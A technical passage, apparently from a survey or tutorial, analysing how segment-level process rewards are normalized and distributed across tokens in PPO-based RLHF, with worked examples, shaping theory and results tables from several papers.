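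To see this in the running example, treat 0.80, 0.08 and 1.80 as running scores from a different kind of reward model, with a score of 0 for the prompt alone. Then add a fourth segment that leaves the score unchanged:

| Segment | Running score | Reward if PPO sums the scores | Reward for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.72 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
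| Total after 3 | | 2.68 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.00 |
| Total after 4 | | 4.48 | 1.80 |

The useless fourth segment adds 1.80 to the sum of scores but nothing to the sum of changes. Splitting a segment in two would not affect the sum of changes either. Difference rewards still need a common scale, but they don't need a mean for each position.

Their theoretical basis is potential-based reward shaping. A potential function $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, and shaping adds

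$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition preserves the optimal policy for any choice of $\Phi$. They also proved a partial converse: adding any other kind of reward may lead to a suboptimal policy, unless one assumes more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that did not have this form.

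The theorem requires that the discount factor in $F$ match the one in the return and that the potential depend only on the state. The original result also requires the potential to stay fixed over time, although the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* cite a later extension to time-varying potentials. In tasks that end, such as writing a response, all final states need the same potential, usually zero. Otherwise the shaping terms would favor some endings over others.

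Difference rewards meet these conditions when $\gamma = 1$. The original reward is $\Phi_K$ for the whole response, placed on the last segment. The potential is the running score, set to zero once the response ends. Shaping adds $\Phi_j - \Phi_{j-1}$ to each earlier segment and $-\Phi_{K-1}$ to the last one, whose reward becomes $\Phi_K - \Phi_{K-1}$. The shaping terms add up to $-\Phi_0$, which is the same for every response to a prompt, so the result also holds with a KL penalty.

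Difference rewards therefore have the same optimal policies as a single whole-response reward. They can make learning easier by providing information sooner, but they can't favor a response that the whole-response score doesn't. But summed segment rewards create a new objective, which may be better or worse.

### Difference rewards in practice

Wu and colleagues used exact difference rewards in a separate experiment on toxic text. After each sentence, they scored the output so far with Perspective, a toxicity classifier, and the sentence's reward was the drop in toxicity from the previous score. These rewards add up to the toxicity of empty text minus that of the full output. Their whole-response baseline used one minus the toxicity of the full output, which differs only by a constant. Without discounting, the two therefore have the same underlying goal, so comparing them tests the effect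 of when the reward arrives.

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* uses the same differences but gives each sentence a learned weight. With equal fixed weights, the preference loss would depend only on the scores at the start and end, so training would produce an ordinary whole-response reward model. Learned weights avoid this, but the intermediate scores no longer cancel, so the shaping theorem no longer applies. In the running example, weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 give a total of 1.05, while weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.68. The weights also depend on the complete response, so later text can change an earlier sentence's reward, as it can with the normalized location $p$.

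*PAMT* (Ye, Fu et al., 2026) applies difference rewards to translation models that reason before they translate. The running score is the log-probability that a frozen reference model assigns to a known good translation, given the source text and the reasoning so far. Each reasoning step's reward is the change in this score, so it is positive if the step makes that translation more likely. The rewards sum to the log-probability with all the reasoning minus the log-probability with none, so splitting the same reasoning into more steps doesn't increase the total.

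PAMT adds these gains to separate rewards for the format and quality of the final output and does not reset the potential to zero at the end. The term $\Phi_K - \Phi_0$ therefore stays in the objective and favors reasoning that makes the reference translation more likely. This preference may well be desirable, but it means PAMT removes the step-count effect without preserving the original optimal policies. Removing the process reward lowered BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, from 29.83 to 28.51 in the training domains and from 32.72 to 32.05 in other domains.

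A position effect can still enter PAMT through its baseline. PAMT has no critic, and its baseline for every token is the average total reward of the responses sampled for the same source text, which it subtracts from the token's return-to-go. Late in the reasoning, most of the gains have already occurred, so the return-to-go excludes them while the average still includes them. If the reasoning helps overall, late tokens therefore get lower advantages than early ones because of their position.

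### The clip and delta rules

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes for their process rewards. The clip rule replaces a step's score $r_k$ with $\min(r_k - \eta,\, 0)$, where $\eta$ is a threshold. Steps that score at or above the threshold get zero and the rest get a negative reward, so adding steps can't raise the total. But clipping also erases the differences among steps above the threshold.

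The delta rule subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

$$r_k^{\Delta} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1}, & k < K-1 \\ r_k, & k = K-1 \\ 0, & k = K. \end{cases}$$

The final step gets no process reward because the correctness reward already covers it. If the running example's three scores belong to the first three steps of a four-step solution, the delta rewards are 0.72, −1.72, 1.80 and 0. Summing them from each step to the end gives 0.80, 0.08, 1.80 and 0. So each intermediate step's return-to-go, excluding the correctness reward, equals its own score, however many steps follow.

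The delta rule resembles potential-based shaping, but its reward at step $k$ depends on step $k+1$, which the policy has not yet written. PPO does not credit tokens with their effect on earlier rewards. If it did, every process score after the first would cancel out of the objective. The delta rule therefore relies on this feature of PPO, which also causes problems for position-aware normalization.

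The rule also still gives the model an incentive to add steps. At any point in a solution, writing the final step earns only the correctness reward, while writing another intermediate step earns the correctness reward plus that step's positive score. Clipping the scores first removes this incentive, because an intermediate step's score is then at most zero.

| Reward for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | MATH accuracy (%) |
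| --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 30.58 |
| Correctness and clip | 30.30 |
| Correctness and delta | 30.68 |
| Correctness, clip and delta | 31.44 |

Both rules prevented the collapse, but the gain over correctness alone is small. The combined rule beat correctness alone on five of six models, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. The MATH test set has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.65 points. The gain may be real, but the stronger result is that the rules stopped process rewards from doing serious harm.

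### Comparing responses at the same step

A same-step baseline uses several responses to the same prompt. At each step, it subtracts the average over the responses that reach that step. It measures position by step index rather than as a fraction of the response. Unlike a fixed curve, it adjusts to the prompt and the current policy.

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version called SPRO, in which each token is a step. SPRO has no separate process reward model. Its running score for response $i$ at token $t$ is the accumulated log-ratio between the policy and the reference model,

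$$\tilde R_{i,t} = \beta \sum_{u=1}^{t} k_{i,u} ,$$

which is the quantity that a KL penalty would subtract. The masked step advantage is this score minus its average over the responses that reach token $t$. SPRO adds it to the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer. If only one response reaches a token, its score equals the average and its masked step advantage is zero, so it gains nothing from being the longest.

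The choice of comparison group strongly affected accuracy in SPRO's ablation. When the log-ratio rewards of all tokens were pooled, accuracy fell to 11.4% by training step 160. With accumulated scores but no same-step comparison, the collapse came later, with accuracy at 11.1% by step 412. The full method was still improving at step 596, when it reached 39.9%. SPRO's responses were nearly a third shorter than GRPO's.

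*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) applies same-step comparisons to models that use tools over several turns. Automatic checks score intermediate results, such as a quoted source or a calculation. For each turn, the paper's GRPO variant subtracts the mean return-to-go of all same-prompt attempts that reach that turn from the attempt's own return-to-go, then divides by the standard deviation. If only one attempt gets that far, it keeps its raw return. Since the rewards are never negative, this can favor the longest attempt.

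The running example shows why it matters whether the software subtracts the average before or after adding up rewards. Suppose the policy samples two more responses to the same prompt, with these invented raw rewards:

| Response | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (running example) | 0.80 | 0.08 | 1.80 | | 2.68 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 3.48 |
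| C | 0.30 | 0.54 | | | 0.84 |
| Same-step mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | |
| A, centered | 0.30 | −0.42 | 0.30 | | 0.18 |
| B, centered | −0.10 | 0.38 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| C, centered | −0.20 | 0.04 | | | −0.16 |

Centering the individual rewards ranks A first, and B gains nothing from having the only fourth segment. If that segment kept its raw reward of 1.00, B's total would be 0.98 and B would rank first by a wide margin.

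Centering the returns-to-go instead gives B the largest advantage at segment 1, even though its opening scored below average. The returns there are 2.68, 3.48 and 0.84, with a mean of 2.33, so B's advantage is +1.15. B's return is high mainly because more rewards follow. Like a critic, this baseline does not remove the reward for extra segments. SPRO avoids this problem because its accumulated score contains no future rewards. Xu and colleagues limit the effect by capping an attempt's total process reward at 1.

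Same-step baselines can make unfair comparisons, because the third segment may be an answer in one response and background in another. Few responses reach the late steps, and those that do may be unusual. With four attempts per prompt, the number Xu and colleagues sampled, the late averages can be very noisy.

### Early collapse in PRPO

Low early rewards can push a policy toward very short outputs. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on process rewards alone, and the model's responses shrank to short, meaningless strings. Their explanation applies to methods that use a segment's centered score as the advantage for every token in it, without adding later rewards.

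Suppose the first $m$ tokens have an average advantage of $-a$ and the next token has a positive advantage $b$. Training makes the early tokens less likely and the next one more likely. By their argument, if $ma > b$, the policy should become less likely to reach the good token. In the running example with global normalization, the first two tokens have an advantage of −0.13 each and the next five have −1.03 each. These sum to −5.41, and the eighth token's advantage of +1.13 is far too small to offset them.

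The derivation assumes that gradients from different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size, and Ding and colleagues describe the proof as incomplete. The derivation also does not apply directly to PPO, where an early token receives credit for later rewards. With the same three normalized rewards, the undiscounted return-to-go at the first segment is −0.03, because the later success almost cancels the early penalties. At the second segment it is 0.10. Both values are before PPO subtracts the critic's prediction. PPO can still favor short outputs when the expected sum of the remaining rewards is negative.

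PRPO normalizes process scores, which lie between 0 and 1, with a fixed mean of 0.5 and a fixed standard deviation of 0.289, the values for a uniform distribution. It then adds the response's outcome reward minus the average outcome reward for that prompt. This raises every token's advantage if the response's outcome reward is above that average and lowers it if the reward is below it, so a weak but necessary early step need not count against a good solution.

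The fixed mean matters because an average over current samples always leaves some segments below it, even when all of them are good. When Ding and colleagues used sample-based statistics instead of fixed values on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best accuracy was similar (64.0% compared with 64.4%), but accuracy later dropped to nearly zero. They attribute the drop to essential steps that scored slightly lower than the rest and received extremely negative advantages.

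It's hard to tell how much PRPO's normalization controls length, because the experiments also penalized responses over 1,024 tokens and the method cuts each response into at most six segments. Accuracy depends heavily on where those cuts fall. It was 64.4% with cuts at entropy peaks, 29.8% with segments of equal length and 2.4% with random cuts.

### What the alternatives require

A fitted position curve needs one calibration set and almost no computation during PPO. It works with a single response per prompt and doesn't require a correct answer. Each alternative lacks at least one of these advantages.

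Difference rewards need a reward model whose score is meaningful for unfinished text. Yin and colleagues trained their model to score separate segments, so subtracting its neighboring scores would not produce valid difference rewards. A suitable left-to-right reward model can produce all the running scores in one pass, whereas Perspective needs a separate call after every sentence. PAMT needs a reference translation and a scoring pass for each reasoning prefix.

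Same-step baselines need several responses per prompt. Enough of those responses must be long enough to compare at late steps, and their segments must line up reasonably well. PRPO also needs a group of responses, along with a reliable outcome reward and process scores with a known range. These requirements are easier to meet in mathematics, where software can check the final answer, than in open-ended conversation, where the reward model may provide the only available judgment.

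## Placing the reward on the last token, on every token, or in equal shares

Normalization leaves one number per segment, and the software then has to decide which tokens receive it. Suppose segment $j$ runs from token $b_j$ to token $e_j$, so it has $n_j = e_j - b_j + 1$ tokens. Three simple rules turn its normalized reward $\hat r_j^{\text{seg}}$ into token rewards $\tilde r_t$:

| Rule | Reward on token $t$ of segment $j$ | Sum over the response |
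| --- | --- | --- |
| Last-token placement | $\hat r_j^{\text{seg}}$ if $t = e_j$, otherwise 0 | $\sum_j \hat r_j^{\text{seg}}$ |
| Even split | $\hat r_j^{\text{seg}} / n_j$ | $\sum_j \hat r_j^{\text{seg}}$ |
| Repetition | $\hat r_j^{\text{seg}}$ | $\sum_j n_j\, \hat r_j^{\text{seg}}$ |

Under all three rules, the PPO code then subtracts the KL penalty $\beta k_t$ from each token's reward. In the running example, the normalized rewards are 0.6, −1.0 and 1.0, on segments of 2, 5 and 3 tokens. Before the KL penalty, the reward vectors are:

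| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-token placement | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Even split | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| Repetition | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

Placing each segment's reward on its last token gives the same total reward as splitting it equally among the segment's tokens, so PPO has the same objective in both cases. Repeating the reward on every token makes the total negative because the weak middle segment is also the longest.

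### Last-token placement with several reward models

Placing the reward on a segment's last token puts it at the first point where the whole segment exists. It also makes it easy to combine reward models that split the text in different places. Wu and colleagues needed this because their three reward models score sub-sentences, sentences and whole answers.

Suppose there are $M$ reward models. Model $m$ divides the response into $K_m$ segments, the $j$-th of which ends at token $e_j^{(m)}$ and gets the score $R_m(x,y,j)$. The reward for token $t$ is then

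$$r_t = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{j=1}^{K_m} \mathbb{1}\big[t = e_j^{(m)}\big]\, w_m\, R_m(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta k_t ,$$

where $w_m$ is the weight of model $m$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each score goes on the last token of its own segment, and scores add up where segments end together. The KL term enters as a plain number, and training does not backpropagate through it.

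Take an invented 20-token answer with two sentences. The first has two sub-sentences, ending at tokens 6 and 12, and the second has only one, ending at token 20. The relevance scores are +1, −1 and +1, the factuality scores are +1 and −1, and the completeness score is 0.4. With the standard weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, and leaving out the KL penalty, only three tokens have nonzero rewards:

| Token | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward |
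| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | +0.3 | | | 0.30 |
| 12 | −0.3 | +0.5 | | 0.20 |
| 20 | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.12 | −0.08 |

The even split also works with several reward models. The software would divide each score by the length of the segment it covers, so every token would get a share of the scores for its sub-sentence, its sentence and the whole answer.

### The even split

Yin and colleagues split each segment's reward evenly among its tokens because some segments had around twenty tokens, and they were concerned that one reward per segment might still be too sparse for PPO to learn from efficiently. The even split gives every token some feedback, and since the shares add up to the segment reward, existing PPO code can use them directly.

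The even split gives every token in a segment the same reward, so it adds no information about individual tokens, whereas a token-level reward model scores each one separately. Ye and colleagues use the same rule for reasoning steps in translation, and point out that it preserves each step's total gain without favoring longer steps.

### Repetition changes the objective

Repeating a segment's reward on every token favors longer segments if their reward is positive, because it multiplies each segment's reward by its length. The policy can increase its total reward by lengthening good segments and shortening bad ones, even if their scores stay the same. If the middle segment of the running example had two tokens instead of five and still scored −1.0, the total under repetition would rise from −0.8 to 2.2. The total would stay at 0.6 under the other two rules.

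With entropy-based segments, this encourages padding with fairly predictable tokens, because a token that the supervised model finds hard to predict starts a new segment.

Repetition can also undo the centering from the normalization step. Position-aware normalization makes the average segment reward roughly zero on the calibration data, where each segment counts once. Under repetition, a segment counts once per token, and its expected contribution is

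$$\mathbb{E}[n\,\hat r^{\text{seg}}] = \mathbb{E}[n]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat r^{\text{seg}}] + \text{Cov}(n, \hat r^{\text{seg}}) \approx \text{Cov}(n, \hat r^{\text{seg}}).$$

A negative covariance therefore favors shorter responses, and a positive one favors longer responses. Yin and colleagues do not report the correlation between segment length and reward.

Repetition also makes the rewards larger relative to the KL penalty at a fixed $\beta$, but it can still be better than no intermediate rewards. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), adding each step's reward to all of its tokens raised accuracy from 48.0% to 50.6%, and dividing the reward unevenly within the step raised it to 53.8%.

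### What the even split does to the policy gradient

The even split and last-token placement have the same objective, but they affect PPO differently. The difference is easiest to see with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, where the advantage is $G_t - V(s_t)$. Subtracting the critic's prediction does not change the expected gradient, so only the return-to-go $G_t$ matters.

Take a segment of $n$ tokens with reward $R$, and let $F$ be the sum of all rewards after the segment. Leaving out the KL penalty, the return-to-go at the segment's $i$-th token is

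$$G^{\text{last}} = R + F, \qquad G^{\text{even}} = \frac{n-i+1}{n}\,R + F, \qquad G^{\text{rep}} = (n-i+1)\,R + F .$$

When a segment's reward $R$ is placed on its last token, every token in the segment gets full credit for it, because no token comes after the reward. When $R$ is split evenly over the segment's $n$ tokens, each token is credited only with its own share and the shares after it, so credit falls from $R$ at the first token to $R/n$ at the last. Ye and colleagues derive the same fraction for their translation steps.

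For the running example, the returns-to-go are:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-token placement | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Even split | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Repetition | −0.8 | −1.4 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The first two rules agree at tokens 1, 3 and 8, where the segments begin, and disagree everywhere else.

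Last-token placement gives the correct credit. A segment's score depends on all of its tokens and on the text before them, so the gradient of its expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_{t \le e} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $e$ is the segment's last token. Every token up to $e$ is multiplied by the full $R$. The even split leaves out part of this sum, namely

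$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{i-1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{b+i-1} \mid s_{b+i-1})\Big],$$

where $b$ is the segment's first token.

PPO normally loses nothing by dropping earlier rewards. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, gives a short proof. Fix everything that happened before a token. An earlier reward is then a constant $c$, and its expected contribution to that token's gradient is

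$$c \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = c\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = c\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

The proof works only if the rewards before a token do not depend on that token. The even split breaks this condition because the reward model scores the complete segment before the software divides the score. The share on token 3 of the running example therefore depends on the choice of token 7.

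Last-token placement satisfies the condition when the reward depends only on text up to the end of the segment. This is true of raw rewards from a left-to-right reward model, but not quite true after position-aware normalization, because later text changes the normalized location $p$. This problem affects all three placement rules.

On average, the even split credits a token with $(n+1)/(2n)$ of its segment's reward, which is 60% for a five-token segment and 52.5% for a twenty-token segment. Tokens later in the segment lose a larger fraction of the reward. If every token lost the same fraction, the effect would be much like a lower learning rate.

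The unequal loss can push PPO toward a worse segment. The last segment of the running example has three tokens and a reward of 1.0, so the even split credits its third token with 0.33. Suppose a different third token led to a six-token segment with a reward of only 0.6. The even split would credit that token with 4/6 of 0.6, or 0.40. PPO would then push toward the six-token segment, although it lowers the response's total reward by 0.4. The even split therefore has a weaker form of the bias toward long, positive segments that comes from repeating the reward on every token. This bias is in the gradient estimate, since the objective does not depend on segment length.

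### Why entropy-based segments limit the damage

The first token of a segment always keeps full credit under the even split. With Yin and colleagues' segmentation rule, it is also the token where the supervised model is least certain, because the model's entropy is above the cutoff there and at or below it for the rest of the segment. If the first token largely determines what follows, giving the later tokens less credit matters little.

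How much credit the even split loses depends on how predictable those later tokens are. A segment's entropy is the sum of its tokens' expected entropies, so entropy is a reasonable but rough measure of each token's share of the choice. For example, the first token of a five-token segment might be an even choice among eight options, with an entropy of 2.08 (natural log). If each of the other four is a 95% to 5% choice between two options, with an entropy of 0.20, the even split loses about 14% of the entropy-weighted credit. If each has an entropy of 1.5, the loss is 37%, close to the 40% loss when all five tokens have equal weight.

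The cutoff alone doesn't guarantee the favorable case. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.75 corresponds to an even choice among almost six tokens, so a segment can still contain plenty of choice. The rule is also based on the supervised model's uncertainty rather than the current policy's, and the two may diverge during training.

Averages also hide cases where one unlikely token spoils an otherwise predictable phrase, such as a wrong year at the end of a date. Suppose the middle segment of the running example scored −1.0 because its last token was wrong. The even split counts −0.2 of the segment's reward against that token and the full −1.0 against the first token, which was correct. Last-token placement penalizes all five tokens equally. Neither rule identifies the mistake, but the even split penalizes the wrong token least.

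The argument is weaker for sentences and longer passages, where many important choices come after the first token. Ye and colleagues split reasoning into steps at blank lines, so a step can contain several sentences. They call the uniform distribution within each step a coarse approximation. It still seems to have helped, because removing the assignment of step gains to tokens lowered the BLEU translation score from 29.83 to 29.33 in the training domains and from 32.72 to 31.62 in other domains.

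### Earlier theory on spreading a reward over steps

Researchers studied this problem in games and robot control before language models. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that when a task gives its reward only at the end, moving that reward to other steps leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as long as every episode keeps the same total. This holds even when the reward for a step depends on later events. Splitting the reward evenly therefore gives the same optimal policies as placing it on the last token, but repeating the full reward on every token generally changes them.

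The theorem is about which policies are best and doesn't ensure that a particular algorithm will find them. PPO leaves rewards that come before a token out of that token's training signal, so it can still follow a biased gradient toward a worse policy, as in the six-token example. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that redistribution methods that use later information can produce rewards with high variance.

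They show that the best redistribution gives each step, on average, the change in expected return it causes. In a segment, each token would get the change it causes in the segment's expected reward. Suppose the expected reward of the running example's middle segment is −0.2 after its first two tokens and −0.9 after its third. The third token would get −0.7, compared with −0.2 under the even split. These rewards depend only on text up to the current token, so dropping earlier rewards from a token's return does not bias the gradient. The even split matches them only if every token changes the expected reward by the same amount. This is unlikely with entropy-based segments, because the first token would often cause the largest change.

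Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, argue more directly that spreading a reward uniformly, the maximum-entropy choice, is natural without prior knowledge of which steps mattered. In their method, the reward for taking an action in a given state is the average return of all past attempts that included that state and action, so actions that appear mostly in successful attempts get higher rewards than actions that appear mostly in failures.

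Their argument only partly applies to text. The state in text generation contains everything written so far, so the same state rarely recurs and there is almost nothing to average. Gangwani and colleagues face a similar problem in continuous control tasks. They use the return of a single attempt and rely on a neural network to generalize across similar states. That network estimates the value of each action, and the policy learns directly from its estimates. PPO's critic isn't used this way at $\lambda = 1$, where it only supplies a baseline.

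They also leave out the constant factor that would divide the return among the steps, because only the relative size of the rewards matters in their setting. But the factor $1/n_j$ varies with segment length, so leaving it out would repeat the full segment reward on every token instead of splitting it evenly. Repeating and splitting are equivalent, up to the scale of the rewards, only if all segments have the same length.

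### Spreading a whole-response reward

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared placing the reward on the final token with spreading the same total reward evenly over the whole response. They used PPO for both, with the same KL target and other settings. Their main method divides the reward unevenly, but the two simpler ones directly compare last-token placement with an even split, treating the whole response as a single segment. The table shows the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

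| Task | Policy | Reward on last token | Reward spread evenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive movie reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Single-turn dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

Spreading the reward gave worse results on the first task, made no difference on the second and gave better results on the third. To test the effect of length, Chan and colleagues had GPT-2 write movie reviews in four length ranges, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. With the reward on the last token, training became less stable as the reviews got longer and often moved away from a good policy it had already reached, while training with the spread reward stayed stable. The researchers did not tune the settings extensively, so other settings might have prevented the failures.

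These results suggest that a biased gradient is often better than a single distant reward. In a long response, spreading the reward evenly cuts the average token's credit almost in half, yet it still trained better on dialogue. The results are weaker evidence for splitting rewards within short segments, because last-token placement with Yin and colleagues' segments already supplies a reward every 10 to 22 tokens on average. The instability Chan and colleagues found appeared in much longer stretches without a reward.

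They also argue that spreading the reward preserves the optimal policy because it is a form of potential-based shaping. Their potential is the final reward multiplied by the share already assigned. The current text determines this potential only if it also determines the rest of the response, as it does when the model always picks the most likely token. They suggest taking expectations when the model samples its tokens, but their even-spread method uses the reward of the sampled response. The optimal policy is still unchanged, because the spread rewards add up to the final reward.

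### The interpolation ablation

Yin and colleagues compared all three rules by training Phi-3-mini Instruct with each. They call last-token placement "no interpolation" because the other tokens get zero reward. All three runs used the segment reward model and position-aware normalization.

| Placement | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | AlpacaEval length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) | Arena-Hard length (tokens) | MT-Bench |
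| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last-token placement | 25.98 | 34.53 | 2,666 | 39.1 | 675 | 7.45 |
| Repetition | 26.34 | 23.48 | 1,795 | 23.0 | 512 | 7.42 |
| Even split | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 | 593 | 7.65 |

The evidence against repeating the reward on every token is fairly strong. This rule scored about 11 points below the other two on raw AlpacaEval and at least 11 points below them on Arena-Hard, where it did worse than the model before PPO (25.1%). It also produced the shortest answers. After length control, it scored 0.4 points higher than last-token placement, but that difference is well within the standard error of about 1.5.

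The choice between last-token placement and the even split is much less clear. The even split leads by 5.1 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and by 0.20 on MT-Bench, while last-token placement leads by 5.1 points on Arena-Hard. The two are tied on raw AlpacaEval, but last-token placement produced answers 18% longer than the even split's, and length control adjusts for that.

The Arena-Hard win rate is not adjusted for length, and last-token placement produced answers that were 14% longer there, so some of its lead may come from the judge's preference for long answers. Length probably does not explain the whole lead, because PPO with a sentence-level reward model produced answers of nearly the same length (671 tokens) and won only 32.8%. Last-token placement won 39.1%, the highest Arena-Hard score in any of Yin and colleagues' results tables, including those for their larger model.

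Longer answers may sometimes be better on Arena-Hard's difficult queries because they contain more of what the user needs. The ablation gives some reason to prefer last-token placement if performance on hard technical questions matters most, and the even split if quality at a given length matters more. Each result comes from one training run, and the 5.1-point gap on Arena-Hard is less than two standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. Repeated runs could change the ranking of these two rules.

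### Do the zeros dilute negative rewards?

Yin and colleagues attribute the results to how each placement affects response length. The long responses they examined from PPO training typically contained some segments with very negative rewards, which should discourage the policy from writing at such length. In their view, last-token placement dilutes these penalties with zeros, so answers become too long, while repeating the reward on every token amplifies them, so answers become too short. They argue that the even split keeps the penalties at a suitable scale because it divides by segment length.

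The explanation fits repetition well. A 15-token segment with a reward of −3 lowers the total by 45 under repetition and by 3 under the other rules. If very negative segments mostly occur in long responses, repetition strongly discourages long responses.

The explanation is harder to accept for last-token placement, because the zeros on the other tokens don't change the sum. A segment with a reward of −3 lowers the total by 3 whether the penalty is on one token or split equally over fifteen. Dividing by segment length keeps a long segment from counting more than a short one, but last-token placement does this too, so division is an advantage only over repeating the full reward on every token.

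The zeros also do not weaken the penalty in the return-to-go. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, last-token placement and the even split give the same penalty to the first token of a segment and to all tokens before the segment, so the choice to begin another segment gets the same credit. Later tokens in the segment receive a larger penalty under last-token placement.

Any dilution must therefore come from how the software estimates advantages. The most likely cause is a $\lambda$ below 1. GAE then gives less weight to rewards further ahead, and last-token placement puts the penalty as far as possible from the segment's first token. Errors in the critic's predictions could also affect the two rules differently. Yin and colleagues' tables of training settings include $\beta$ and the learning rates but not $\lambda$, so they do not show how strong the effect of $\lambda$ was.

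Another possible cause is a cap on individual token rewards, which some PPO code applies. With a cap of ±10, a segment reward of −30 on one token would shrink to −10, whereas fifteen shares of −2 would stay unchanged. The result would look like dilution by the zeros, but the cap would be the cause. Position-aware normalization can produce rewards this large when the fitted standard deviation is close to zero.

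Training with each rule at $\lambda = 1$ and no cap on token rewards could separate these explanations. If last-token placement still produced longer answers, the remaining explanations would be the critic, the even split's biased gradient and chance variation between runs.

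## Dividing a segment's reward unevenly among its tokens

Last-token placement and the even split are special cases of a more general rule. Give each token $t$ of segment $j$ a weight $w_t$, and multiply the segment's reward by it:

$$\tilde r_t = w_t\,\hat r_j^{\text{seg}}, \qquad \sum_{t=b_j}^{e_j} w_t = 1 .$$

The even split sets every weight to $1/n_j$, while last-token placement sets the final weight to 1 and the others to 0. Any weights that sum to 1 preserve the segment's total, so PPO's objective stays the same. Yin and colleagues tested only these two choices and repetition, whose weights sum to $n_j$. Other researchers have looked for better weights inside the reward model or the policy.

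### What uneven weights do in PPO

Suppose a method assigns the weights 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to the tokens in the running example's middle segment, which has a reward of −1.0. In the table, "credit" is the segment's contribution to each token's return-to-go with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, before the KL penalty.

| Token | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward, uneven | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
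| Reward, even | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Credit, uneven | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Credit, even | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The first token's reward triples, but its credit stays at −1.0 because its credit always includes the whole segment's reward. The credit of the other four tokens falls by half. This is reasonable if token 3 determined the rest of the segment. If the later tokens involved real choices, the uneven split loses more of the correct gradient than the even split, because the average token's credit is 40% of the segment's reward instead of 60%.

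In general, token $t$ gets credit $\hat r_j^{\text{seg}} \sum_{k=t}^{e_j} w_k$. With nonnegative weights, the magnitude of this credit never increases from one token to the next within a segment. If token 7 was the mistake and a method gave it a weight of 0.6, its credit would be −0.6, three times what it gets under the even split. But tokens 3 to 6 would get −1.0, −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7. So at $\lambda = 1$, PPO can't single out a late token within one response, however good the weights are. Two of the methods below avoid this problem by multiplying each token's advantage directly by its weight.

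### Attention weights

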